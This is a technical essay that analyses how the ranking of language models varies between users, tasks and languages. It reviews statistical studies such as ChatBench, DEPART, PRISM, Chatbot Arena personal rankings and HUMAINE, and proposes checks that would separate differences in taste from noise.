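Riedl and Weidmann estimate that using GPT-4o raises people's performance by 29 percentage points and using Llama raises it by 23. GPT-4o's 6-point advantage is again much smaller than the gap between the models alone. These gains are larger than the simple differences in the table, which average about 20 points for GPT-4o and 8 to 12 for Llama. The IRT estimates adjust for question difficulty and user ability. Converting log-odds to percentage points may explain part of the discrepancy, since the size of the gain then depends on how difficult the question is. But the questions people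 answered alone were chosen at random, so there is no obvious reason for an adjustment to double the gain from Llama. The simple differences are a safer guide to how many more questions people got right.

Less able users gained the most from AI, although the most able users still had the best results. Part of the difference in gains may come from the percentage scale, which leaves able users less room to improve.

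### One model per person

Each participant in ChatBench used only one model, so users are nested in models. The variance of collaborative ability therefore includes both V_UM and the variance of a general skill at using AI. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge a similar limit, writing that the term for a particular pairing of person and AI is "not identifiable" with a single AI partner.

The separate solo ability measures how well a person does without any model. The difference between the person's two abilities describes the benefit from the one model they used, so it doesn't show whether they would benefit equally from the other model.

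The design can detect the part of the interaction that depends on a trait measured apart from the model. For example, an analyst could test whether people with high solo ability gain more from GPT-4o than from Llama, while people with low solo ability do not. The same test could use theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know or think, which Riedl and Weidmann find predicts success with AI but not success alone. If theory of mind predicted success with one model better than with the other, the gap between the models would vary with people's theory of mind. The design would still miss preferences or habits that no measured trait predicts.

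Riedl and Rosas did test whether the benefit of collaborative ability varies with the difficulty of the question. Letting it vary didn't improve predictions, so someone who is good at working with AI seems to have about the same advantage in log-odds on easy and hard questions. This is evidence about how users and tasks interact, but it doesn't show whether different models suit different people.

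A modest change to the design would be enough to estimate V_UM. Suppose each of 650 people used one model for four questions and the other model for five, in random order, with success rates near 75%. The running example has a V_UM of 0.30 on the log-odds scale, so the true gap between a person's performance with the two models would have a variance of 0.60 across people. Chance would add about 2.4 to the variance of the observed gap. The estimate of 0.60 would have a standard error of roughly 0.17, small enough to detect the interaction in the population. But only about 20% of the variance in the observed gap would reflect lasting differences between people, so the gap observed for one person would be a poor estimate of that person's true gap.

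### Did people simply copy the answer?

A person can do well with AI by adopting whatever answer it gives. Differences in collaborative ability might then mostly reflect how readily people copy. In the pilot studies, Chang and colleagues found 66 cases in which a user's answer changed from wrong to right after a conversation. In 63 of them, the new answer matched the model's.

If collaborative ability is mostly a readiness to copy the model, a person's ability can't be the same with every model. In high school maths, someone who always submitted the model's own answer would score 85% with GPT-4o and 64% with Llama, while someone who ignored the model would score about 43% with either. The gap between the models would be 21 points for the first user and zero for the second, which is a user-by-model interaction even if neither user prefers a particular model.

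The best strategy is to copy the model's answers selectively, which requires some idea of when the model is right. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, propose an IRT framework for studying how people perceive AI teammates. These perceptions may be specific to one model, since a user who has learned where Llama goes wrong may misjudge GPT-4o.

Riedl and Rosas reply to the copying objection by looking at questions that the AI could not solve alone. Copying should not help on these questions, yet people still did better with AI than without it (effect 0.80, interval 0.59 to 1.01). An effect of that size in log-odds would raise a 40% chance of success to about 60%. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80, interval 0.53 to 0.96). Riedl and Rosas argue that the pattern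 would differ between the two kinds of question if the gains came only from copying.

This reply assumes that a model that fails a question alone will also fail it in conversation. Chang and colleagues found many exceptions among conversations that ended in a correct answer even though the model alone solved the question less than 10% of the time. The model gave the user the correct answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% of those with Llama. In those cases, the user could still have copied the answer, although the way they asked may have helped the model find it.

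Riedl and Rosas would probably still count such cases as synergy, since they define it as information that appears only when person and AI work together. Their argument does make it unlikely that people merely adopted the model's benchmark answers. But if part of the skill is getting good answers out of a model, the skill may depend on the model. Someone good at prompting Llama may have less of an advantage with a model that answers well with less help.

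### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the ChatBench comparison with models from 2026, and better models could change the results considerably. On elementary maths, GPT-4o already scored 99% alone, while its users scored 90% to 92%. With a model that solved all 396 questions, almost every remaining error would come from how people asked or what they did with the answer. Researchers also couldn't use the same questions to retest the reply to the copying objection, because that test needs questions the AI can't solve.

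In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with the help of small and medium-sized models that retrieve documents before responding. With every size of model, people and assistant together were more accurate than the assistant alone, whereas in ChatBench GPT-4o did better alone in four of the five subjects. Accuracy was significantly higher with 8-billion-parameter models than with 3-billion-parameter ones. The analysis has random effects for participants and questions but no participant-by-model term, so it can't show whether different models suit different people.

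### One dimension and local independence

Most IRT models assume that a single ability explains a test-taker's performance on all items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends checking this assumption with item factor analysis, which looks for groups of items on which the same test-takers do unusually well or badly. Such groups may point to several abilities or to side effects such as question format. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* investigates how many factors underlie the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

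The finding that solo and collaborative ability differ is evidence against a single dimension of ability. Collaborative ability may also have several parts. ChatBench can't show whether someone who works well with AI on maths also works well with it on moral questions, because each participant saw only one subject.

IRT also assumes local independence, which means that once the abilities and difficulties are known, one answer gives no further information about another. The answer-first condition may violate this assumption because participants answered the same question twice. After the conversation, 10% of correct first answers became wrong, while 54% of wrong ones became right. Differences in ability and difficulty explain some of this pattern, since an able person on an easy question is likely to be right both times. But people may also stick to an answer because they have committed to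 it, which would make their two answers dependent even after accounting for ability and difficulty.

Answers from different users can also depend on each other. If Llama misinterprets a particular question, its answer may mislead everyone who uses it for that question. A task-by-model term accounts for this dependence. Leaving out either this term or the user-by-model term makes the results look too precise.

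*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) cites a textbook for the claim that IRT tolerates moderate violations of these assumptions. Its experiments can't confirm the claim, because they use artificial data generated to follow the two-parameter model. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Fast methods gave unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few language models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Slower classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. ChatBench has hundreds of human test-takers and is closer to an ordinary exam in that respect.

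An analyst could check how much the repeated questions matter by fitting the two-ability model only to people in the direct condition, none of whom answered the same question twice. But each of them answered only three questions alone, so the estimates of their solo ability would be very rough.

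## Differences in tasks as a source of differences between users

Users who agree about every answer can still need different models if their tasks differ, as in the earlier example of code and verse. These differences are easier to predict than differences in taste, since they depend only on what a user asks for and how well each model does that kind of task.

### Task weights

Suppose Model A is 0.5 points better than Model B at coding, and Model B is 0.5 points better at writing. A user whose tasks are 80% coding and 20% writing gains 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points per task on average by choosing Model A. A user whose tasks are 80% writing and 20% coding gains the same amount by choosing Model B.

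In general, let w_k be the share of a user's tasks that are of kind k, and let D_k be the average user's gap between the two models on that kind of task. The user's expected gap is the weighted sum:

expected gap = Σ w_k D_k = (M_A − M_B) + Σ w_k (TM_Ak − TM_Bk)

Here TM_Ak is Model A's task-by-model effect, averaged over tasks of kind k. The weights add up to 1, so they affect only the task-by-model effects, not the difference in general quality.

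A leaderboard also has weights, the shares v_k of each kind of task among its prompts. On a leaderboard with 30% coding and 70% writing, Model B leads by 0.2 points, even though the user with 80% coding is 0.3 points better off with Model A. The difference between the two gaps is Σ (w_k − v_k) D_k, or 0.5 points. It would be zero if the user had the same mix of tasks as the leaderboard, or if the gap between the models were the same for every kind of task.

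### Differences in judgement on the same task

The weighted sum assumes that the user judges answers as the average user does. Let J_k be the amount by which the user's own gap on tasks of kind k differs from D_k when everyone rates the same answers. Then:

user's gap − leaderboard's gap = Σ (w_k − v_k) D_k + Σ w_k J_k

The first sum is the task-mix part and the second is the judgement part. Suppose the user whose tasks are 80% coding dislikes Model A's habit of commenting every line, and rates its code only 0.1 points above Model B's instead of 0.5. J is then −0.4 for coding and zero for writing, so the judgement part is 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32. The user's gap is −0.2 + 0.5 − 0.32 = −0.02. Reweighting the leaderboard by this user's tasks predicts a 0.3-point lead for Model A, but the user would be about equally happy with either model.

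When users bring their own tasks, an analysis that leaves out the kind of task includes the task-mix part in the user-by-model interaction. The task-mix part is the task-by-model variance between kinds of task, multiplied by the average user's sum of squared deviations from the typical weights. In the running example, V_TM is 0.12. If all of that variance is between coding and writing, and half the users have 80% coding tasks while the other half have 80% writing tasks, the task-mix part adds 0.12 × (0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.02 to a V_UM of 0.09. If each user instead specialised in one of many kinds of task, it would add almost 0.12, which is more than the 0.09 from taste. If the 0.12 came from differences between individual prompts, it would average out over a user's many tasks and add almost nothing.

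An analyst who knows what kind each task is can remove most of the task-mix part with a formula such as:

```
rating ~ model * kind + (1 | user) + (1 | user:kind)
         + (1 | user:model) + (1 | task)
```

The term `model * kind` gives each model a separate average for each kind of task. The `user:model` variance then reflects users' judgement and any differences between tasks that the categories are too broad to capture. For example, two programmers who use different languages may still seem to differ in taste.

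### The size of task-by-model effects

*DEPART* measures these effects across benchmarks and languages. It tests seven open models, with about 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on 15 multilingual benchmarks in 63 languages. Each observation is one model's accuracy on one benchmark in one language. Nine benchmarks, mainly multiple-choice tests of knowledge, count as tests of understanding, and six benchmarks on maths and common sense count as tests of reasoning. For each group, a Bayesian mixed model has fixed effects for the benchmarks and for measured features, such as a language's distance from English. These are the shares of the remaining variance, with standard deviations in percentage points of accuracy:

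| Source | Understanding, share | Understanding, SD | Reasoning, share | Reasoning, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 66.7% | 14.9 | 12.7% | 5.7 |
| Benchmark-by-model | 13.6% | 6.1 | 46.3% | 11.9 |
| Model-by-language | 6.9% | 4.4 | 9.4% | 5.3 |
| Model-specific effect of word splitting | 1.4% | 1.5 | 12.1% | 5.8 |
| Benchmark-by-language | 3.6% | 3.1 | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| Languages | 1.5% | 1.7 | 1.4% | 1.8 |
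| Residual | 6.3% | 4.2 | 13.8% | 6.5 |

A model that does well on one understanding benchmark tends to do well on the others. With enough languages to average out the smaller terms, the correlation between models' scores on two random benchmarks would be 66.7 / (66.7 + 13.6) = 0.83 for understanding, but only 12.7 / (12.7 + 46.3) = 0.22 for reasoning. If the effects are normally distributed, two random reasoning benchmarks would rank two random models in opposite orders 43% of the time, compared with 19% for understanding benchmarks. A model's score on common sense is therefore little help to someone who needs a model for maths.

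The contrast may partly reflect the format of the tests. The maths benchmarks require the model to write out a solution, while the common-sense benchmarks use the probability the model assigns to each of several given answers. A model could do well in one format and poorly in the other even if its reasoning ability were similar in both subjects. The sample is also small, with only seven models, and includes no leading commercial system.

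*DEPART* removes differences in difficulty between benchmarks before calculating shares of variance, but *AI Cartography* (2026) includes them. In its analysis of a leaderboard with more than 4,000 open models, the benchmark accounts for 43% to 46% of the variance and the model's architecture for 4% to 6%. Some of the benchmark share may be difficulty common to all models, which doesn't affect the choice between them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of language model agents, attributes 45.2% of the variance to model identity, more than to any other source. But the model share is this high only in versions of the analysis that let the weight given to a model's abilities vary by environment.

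Task-by-model effects could also be due to luck, if a model happened to answer well on the day of the test. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeats each test and finds that differences between whole runs explain only 0.6% of the variance when comparing models. Interactions between systems and benchmarks, or between systems and single questions, explain much more. However, about a quarter of the variance remains unexplained, and some of this probably comes from questions that a model answers correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

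For a user with many tasks, the important interactions are those between models and recognisable kinds of task. Hardy and colleagues analyse nine agent benchmarks jointly and find that the main effect of models is smaller than the interaction between models and single tasks, but larger than the interaction between models and whole benchmarks. They conclude that a developer would ideally choose a model for each task rather than for a group of tasks, though few users can do this.

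The simple rankings on these nine benchmarks nevertheless differ widely. Kendall rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks range from −0.40 to 0.59 with a median of about 0.20, so a typical pair of benchmarks agrees on the order of only about 60% of model pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from small samples of tasks and from differences in the benchmarks' scaffolds. The estimated size of the interaction between tasks and models also depends heavily on the method. Within single benchmarks, the main Bayesian analysis attributes 1% to 11% of the variance to this interaction, while an alternative method that compares distances between scores attributes 40% to 57% to it.

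### Language as a fact about the user

A user may ask for code one day and a recipe the next, but someone who writes in Tamil probably does so most days. In the formula, such a user has a weight close to 1 on a single language. An analyst who sees only user IDs and ratings can't distinguish the effect of that language from a lasting personal taste. Language is still partly a feature of the task, because a bilingual user can switch to English when a model works better in it.

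In *DEPART*, the model-by-language interaction has a standard deviation of 4.4 points on understanding tests and 5.3 on reasoning tests. The gap between two randomly chosen models therefore changes from one language to another with a standard deviation of about 9 points on understanding and 11 on reasoning. Differences in general quality produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 21 points on understanding but only 8 on reasoning, so changing the language can easily reverse the order of two models on reasoning tests.

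These figures probably understate the role of language, because they exclude variance explained by several measured features, such as how finely a model's tokeniser splits words in a given language. Fine splitting hurts some models more than others, and this difference accounts for another 12.1% of the variance on reasoning. However, two of the seven models come from Sarvam, whose models focus on Indian languages. The interaction might be smaller in a set of models without that focus.

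### People who choose their own topics

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people chose their own topics and rated the answers of several models. The data date from late 2023, before the PRISM-X study. The models are now old, so their rankings matter here only as evidence of how much rankings can shift.

The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on a controversial topic. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see.

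People's backgrounds had some influence on what they discussed. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans. Even after accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between topics and personal characteristics were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

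To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues used data from 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of conversations of each type. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans were included. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa.

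Kirk and colleagues warn that differences in topic, as well as taste, could cause the regional shifts. In their example, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about extraterrestrial life, so men seem to dislike GPT-4. Balancing the types of conversation reduces this problem, but people in different regions can still raise different topics within each type. The shifts could also be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 participants were unstable, and the shifts of seven places are among the largest across 21 models and many subgroups.

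A comparison of PRISM with Chatbot Arena also suggests that tasks influence model rankings. Among the 14 models in both datasets, GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Arena, and open models such as Zephyr-7b ranked higher. Arena prompts involve more coding and practical work, whereas PRISM participants were encouraged to discuss values and controversies. But the ranking differences could also come from differences between the participants, or from PRISM's instruction that models answer in 50 words or fewer.

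In 40 cases in PRISM, the task was constant because at least two people rated the same answer to the same prompt. Their highest and lowest ratings differed by 35.4 points on average. One greeting received ratings of 1, 24 and 100. When one person received identical answers from two or more models, the ratings differed by only 5.8 points on average. People are probably less consistent than this suggests, because most of them saw the identical answers side by side.

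The 35.4 points reflect differences between people rather than tasks, but these include differences in how leniently people rate as well as in what they like. Kirk and colleagues say their data can't separate differences in how people use the scale from differences in their preferences. Leniency doesn't seem to distort the ranking of the models, which hardly changed when Kirk and colleagues adjusted each person's ratings for it.

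Kirk and colleagues also tried to predict 30,049 ratings from seven features of the answers, such as length, lists and refusals. A refusal lowered the rating by about 9 points, but the seven features explained only 6% of the variance. The regression has no terms for the participant, model or conversation, so the other 94% includes participants' leniency and taste, model quality, topic and noise in unknown proportions. They call for further work that includes such terms.

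### Leaderboards that users can reweight

If a leaderboard reports results by kind of task, readers can apply the task-mix formula themselves. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *Who Defines "Best"?*. They began with 135,634 votes on 53 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), covering April to July 2025. When they sorted the prompts by topic, about 30% concerned software development and AI.

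The overall ranking works well for some topics. The rankings for home maintenance, applied engineering and servers each have a correlation above 0.93 with it. The correlation is lower for building web pages (0.70) and for data processing and analysis (0.60), where three Claude models reach the top five although none is in the overall top 20. The model minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Some of the differences between rankings are noise, because rankings based on fewer votes are less certain. A topic with 5% of the votes has standard errors about 4.5 times as large as those of the full leaderboard.

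The tool displays the topics as a tree. Users select the topics they care about, give some extra weight and read example prompts, while the tool recalculates the ranking. Jung and colleagues tried it with ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models. In 45-minute sessions, they used it to choose among ten models for a scenario such as a tutoring chatbot. One participant had expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the selected topics. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate in maths education because it came from very few votes.

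These interviews suggest that people can understand and use such a tool. The study did not test whether participants later preferred the models they had chosen, and ten people would be too few to tell.

Reweighting also leaves the voters' judgements within each topic unchanged. People who ask for code cast most of the votes on code, so a reader who gives coding more weight also gives programmers' tastes more influence. Even in mathematics, votes reflect more than correctness. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to 2,143 problems. When only one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time, and when both were correct, they still picked a winner 56% of the time. A reader who only wants correct answers therefore needs a different measure. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that user-defined weights make disagreements between evaluators visible but do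 not resolve them.

A tool that also covers judgement has to ask users how they judge answers as well as what they work on. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) lets users select topics and write their own criteria, and a model trained on human preferences then ranks the language models accordingly. As evidence that the rankings are reliable, the paper reports that reversing the criteria roughly reverses the ranking. This shows that the tool responds to the criteria, but users may still disagree with the ranking. Users may also be unable to put their criteria into words. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) instead computes rankings from each user's votes and examines whether topic and writing style explain the differences between users' rankings.

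## Rankings fitted to single users and to groups

If different models suit different people, a ranking based on one person's votes should differ from the overall ranking. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan calculated such personal rankings in *Personalized Benchmarking* and found that most had little in common with the overall one. But each person cast only a few dozen votes on 20 models, so chance affects these rankings a lot and would make them differ even if everyone had the same taste.

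### Personal rankings for 115 Arena users

The data are an early public set of Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models from 2023. Of the 13,383 users in it, 115 had cast at least 25 votes. These users wrote 59 different prompts each on average, and the most active wrote 380. Gârbacea and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's votes. They also calculated each user's Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every model starts at 1,000 points, and each vote changes the ratings of the two models in it:

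new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 0.5 against a model with the same rating and 0.91 against a model 400 points lower.

The table summarises the rank correlations between each user's ranking and the overall ranking. Each correlation covers only the models that user had judged.

| | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
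|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.043 | 0.432 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −0.009 to 0.095 | 0.387 to 0.478 |
| Standard deviation across users | 0.283 | 0.257 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.547 and 0.747 | −0.317 and 0.903 |
| Users below 0.5 | 108 of 115 | 80 of 115 |
| Users with a significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that "aggregate benchmarks fail to capture individual preferences for most users". They call the overall ranking actively misleading for users whose own rankings correlate negatively with it, and recommend separate rankings for different types of user. They think the Bradley-Terry results may reflect individual preferences better, while Elo smooths some of them away.

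### The correlation to expect if everyone agreed

The study's significance tests compare the correlations with zero, the value expected for unrelated rankings. To show that users disagree, the study would have to find correlations lower than those for users who all have the same taste, which are also well below 1 because of noise.

Suppose that all users agree and that the models' strengths have a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds. The stronger of two random models would then win about 67% of votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a similar rate in a larger set of Arena votes, where the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes when the two ratings were at least 20 points apart.

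A user with 59 votes sees each of the 20 models about six times. If a model has a chance p of winning a vote, the vote provides p(1 − p) units of statistical information about its strength, or 0.21 on average in this example. These votes provide about 1.24 units per model, so each estimated strength has a standard error of 1/√1.24 = 0.90. The variance of the estimates is 1.30, with 0.49 from real differences between models and 0.81 from noise. The expected correlation between the estimates and the true strengths is √(0.49/1.30) = 0.61, even though users in this example don't disagree with one another.

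The next table repeats this calculation for different numbers of votes. The last column is for the case where personal taste varies as much as general quality, as in the running example, so V_UM is also 0.49.

| Votes by one user | Appearances per model | Standard error | Expected correlation if all agree | Expected correlation if V_UM = V_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
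| 59 | 5.9 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With unlimited votes, the correlation would clearly show whether tastes differ, but strong personal taste lowers it by only 0.09 with 59 votes and 0.04 with 25.

Ties reduce the expected correlations further. Chen and colleagues report that 18.7% of Arena votes were ties and another 17.0% were for "both are bad". If these votes give no information about the order of the models, only about 38 of 59 votes are useful, and the expected correlation under full agreement falls to 0.53. For a user with 25 votes, it falls to 0.37. The mean correlation for Elo, 0.43, lies between these two figures, so it is not evidence that users disagree. It doesn't show that they agree either, because strong personal taste would lower the 0.53 only to 0.47. These expected correlations are rough, and slightly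 too high because the calculation treats the strengths of a model's opponents as known.

The same noise affects the other results. A correlation across 20 models has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. If the expected correlation is 0.53, about a third of users who fully share the overall taste would fall below that threshold. Random orderings of 20 models would give correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√19 = 0.23, so chance could account for most of the 0.28 observed for the Bradley-Terry correlations. Gârbacea and colleagues interpret that wide spread as a sign that users differ in how far they agree with the overall ranking.

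Simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also show how imprecise personal rankings can be. With 20 items, the confidence interval for an item's place in one user's ranking covered 16.4 positions on average, compared with 10.2 for its place in the aggregate ranking. The intervals were conservative, since they contained the true position in every repetition.

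### Two methods and the same votes

The Elo and Bradley-Terry rankings come from the same votes by the same people, so differences in taste can't explain why one method gives a mean correlation of 0.43 and the other 0.04. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes Elo as an approximation to the Bradley-Terry model that updates after each comparison. With plenty of votes, the two methods should produce similar rankings.

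Bradley-Terry and Elo rankings can differ considerably when there are few votes. Suppose a user sees Model A once and votes for it, and sees Model B six times and votes for it five times, always against average opponents. The maximum-likelihood estimate of Model A's strength is infinite, because raising its strength always makes its single win more probable. Model B's estimate is the logarithm of 5, or 1.6, so the Bradley-Terry ranking places Model A first. Elo places Model B first, with between 1,054 and 1,060 points depending on when it lost, compared with 1,016 for Model A. Elo's common starting value works like shrinkage, because a model needs several wins to move far from it. However, Elo scores depend on the order of votes, and *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, uses the Bradley-Terry model for this reason.

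Undefeated and winless models are common in small samples. A model with an even chance in every vote has a 25% chance of winning all or losing all of three votes, and a 3% chance with six. A user with 25 votes will often have several such models among the 20. Ties can help if the software counts them as half a win and half a loss, as *SciArena* does, because a model with even one tie then has neither all wins nor all losses, though the estimate is still very uncertain.

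Each user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's own votes, so smoothing pulls them towards equality. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo's moderate correlation with the overall ranking reflects smoothing towards the aggregate, but the overall ranking plays no part in the calculation. The positive correlation must come from the votes themselves, which suggests that most of these users share at least some of the general taste.

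Extreme disagreement between users is also an implausible explanation for the correlation of 0.04. With a standard error of 0.90, personal tastes would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 16 in log-odds to bring the expected correlation that low. The generally stronger model would then win only about 51% of votes, but in the Arena it wins close to 67%.

Undefeated models may not fully explain the result either, because an undefeated model is still more likely to be strong than weak. A mean so close to zero could also result from a numerical problem, such as a fit that stopped before reaching a solution. The individual estimates and their standard errors would show whether this happened.

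### Checks that would separate taste from noise

The most direct check is to simulate users who all have the same taste. The analyst keeps each user's list of model pairs but replaces every vote with one drawn at random using the win probabilities from the overall ranking, then fits personal rankings to the simulated votes. If the resulting Bradley-Terry correlations also averaged 0.04, the published figure would not be evidence that users' tastes differ.

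Another check is to split each user's votes into two random halves and rank the models separately in each. In the illustration with 59 votes, the rankings from two halves would correlate at 0.23 if everyone agreed, whether the halves came from the same user or from different users. If V_UM were as large as V_M, the correlation would be 0.37 for halves from the same user and only 0.19 for halves from different users. Averaged over 115 users, that difference should be easy to detect. The votes might therefore be enough to show whether users differ, even though they are too few to establish any one user's ranking. Users who differ only in what they ask could also produce this pattern, so the analyst would need to compare halves on similar topics.

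*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses split halves to answer a similar question about language models. It measures how irrelevant text in the prompt changes each model's accuracy on each question, and finds that the affected questions differ from model to model. To check whether noise could explain this, it splits each model's repeated trials in half and correlates the halves. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average correlation is 0.73, which the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), converts into a reliability of 0.84 for all the trials. Every model's reliability is at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still appear as at least 0.22. The observed correlations between models are near zero, which is too low for noise alone to explain.

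The third check is to fit a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with random UM effects. In the illustration with strong personal taste, the fit would keep only about 37% of the difference between a typical user's estimates and the overall ranking, and treat the rest as noise. If V_UM were close to zero, all the personal rankings would be almost identical. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* fits a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with parameters for individual annotators to reduce overfitting, though it studies answers to mental healthcare questions, not rankings of language models.

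Gârbacea and colleagues report none of these checks, and nobody else appears to have published them for individual Arena users. The checks can't be run on some versions of the data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, uses data that include the language, date and task type of each Arena vote but not the voter's identity, so it treats every vote as coming from a separate user.

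### Predicting personal rankings from topics and style

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict personal ratings from what users wrote. They described each user by 10 numbers for topics and 768 for writing style, and trained neural networks on 97 of the 115 users to predict ratings for all 20 models. For the other 18 users, they compared the predictions with a baseline that gave everyone the average ratings of the 97. The errors are in standard deviations:

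| | Average error of baseline | Average error of network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.688 | 0.450 | 35% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.510 | 0.450 | 12% |

They interpret the improvement as evidence that topics and style contain information about personal preferences. If the improvement is real, some of it may come from differences in tasks rather than in preferences.

Gârbacea and colleagues chose the networks' design by searching for the lowest error on the same 18 users, so the error they reported is probably too low. A search over many designs can find one that happens to suit such a small group.

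The baseline is also easy to beat. It predicts the mean, but the median is the constant that minimises average absolute error, and the two can differ a lot if some ratings are extreme. The Elo networks used a training method that favours predictions near the median, so they could have beaten the mean without learning anything about individual users. The Bradley-Terry ratings do seem to contain extreme values, since the baseline's average error would be about 0.80 rather than 0.51 if they followed a bell curve. A few very large estimates, such as those for undefeated models, would explain this, because they would inflate the standard deviation while leaving most ratings near the mean. Comparing the networks with each model's median rating would show how much of the improvement comes from learning about individual users.

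### HUMAINE and differences between age groups

Rankings for groups are much more precise, because they combine votes from many people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a study of 28 models with 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The authors work at Prolific, the website that also supplied ChatBench's participants. They recruited people from 22 overlapping groups based on age, ethnicity and politics in each country.

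Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or a tie on each of four qualities and overall. Each comparison therefore produced five judgements, so the total of 119,890 amounts to roughly one comparison per participant.

Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, each model appears about 143 times, and its estimated strength has a standard error of roughly 0.2 in log-odds, compared with 0.90 when the ranking is fitted to one user with 59 votes.

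The analysis is a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. For each participant, Model A's advantage over Model B is

advantage = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to e^advantage, ν and e^−advantage, where ν measures how readily people choose a tie. For each characteristic, Petrova and colleagues estimate how much the adjustments vary and shrink them accordingly. The prior favours small differences between groups, with adjustments of around 0.1 in log-odds for any one characteristic. They weight each group by its share of the population in census data.

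Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age made the largest difference to the rankings. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

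Many models in the lower part of the ranking were too close to tell apart, so small errors could move them several places. But rankings for political and ethnic groups of similar size shifted only about half as much as those for age groups, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the shift by age. Differences in topic could also contribute, as in PRISM, because people chose what to talk about and the analysis has no term for topic.

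An earlier account of the project, Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), covers 27 models and also identifies age as the main source of disagreement. It reports that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. It found more disagreement across ethnic groups than across political groups, while the later paper found the reverse, so the difference between those two is probably too small to matter.

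How often participants declared a tie depended much more on the question than on their age. They declared a tie in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety but in only 10% of judgements about the overall winner. For the overall winner, the share of ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest group to 12.5% among the oldest. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the qualities that distinguish models for younger people may be less noticeable to older people. But a group that declares more ties doesn't necessarily prefer different models.

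The statistical model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, although the effect of age might depend on politics. Petrova and colleagues used tie rates to check for such interactions and found that they accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation between groups defined by combinations of these characteristics. This check has the same problem. Two groups with identical tie rates could still prefer opposite language models, so it doesn't show whether the statistical model misses differences in preference.

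### Variation between groups and within them

Differences between groups can account for only part of the differences between individuals:

V_UM = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Without the last term, the two sides would be equal only if all members of each group had the same taste. If every group had the same average, the variance between groups would be zero, however much individuals disagreed.

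Suppose young people rate Model A 0.2 points above Model B on average, middle-aged people rate the two equally, and older people rate Model A 0.2 points below Model B. If the three groups are equally large, the variance between groups is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 = 0.027. The gap between two models has a total variance of 0.18 across users in the running example, so age accounts for 15% of it. If preferences within each group follow a bell curve, 30% of young people prefer Model B, and an age-specific leaderboard would rank the wrong model first for them.

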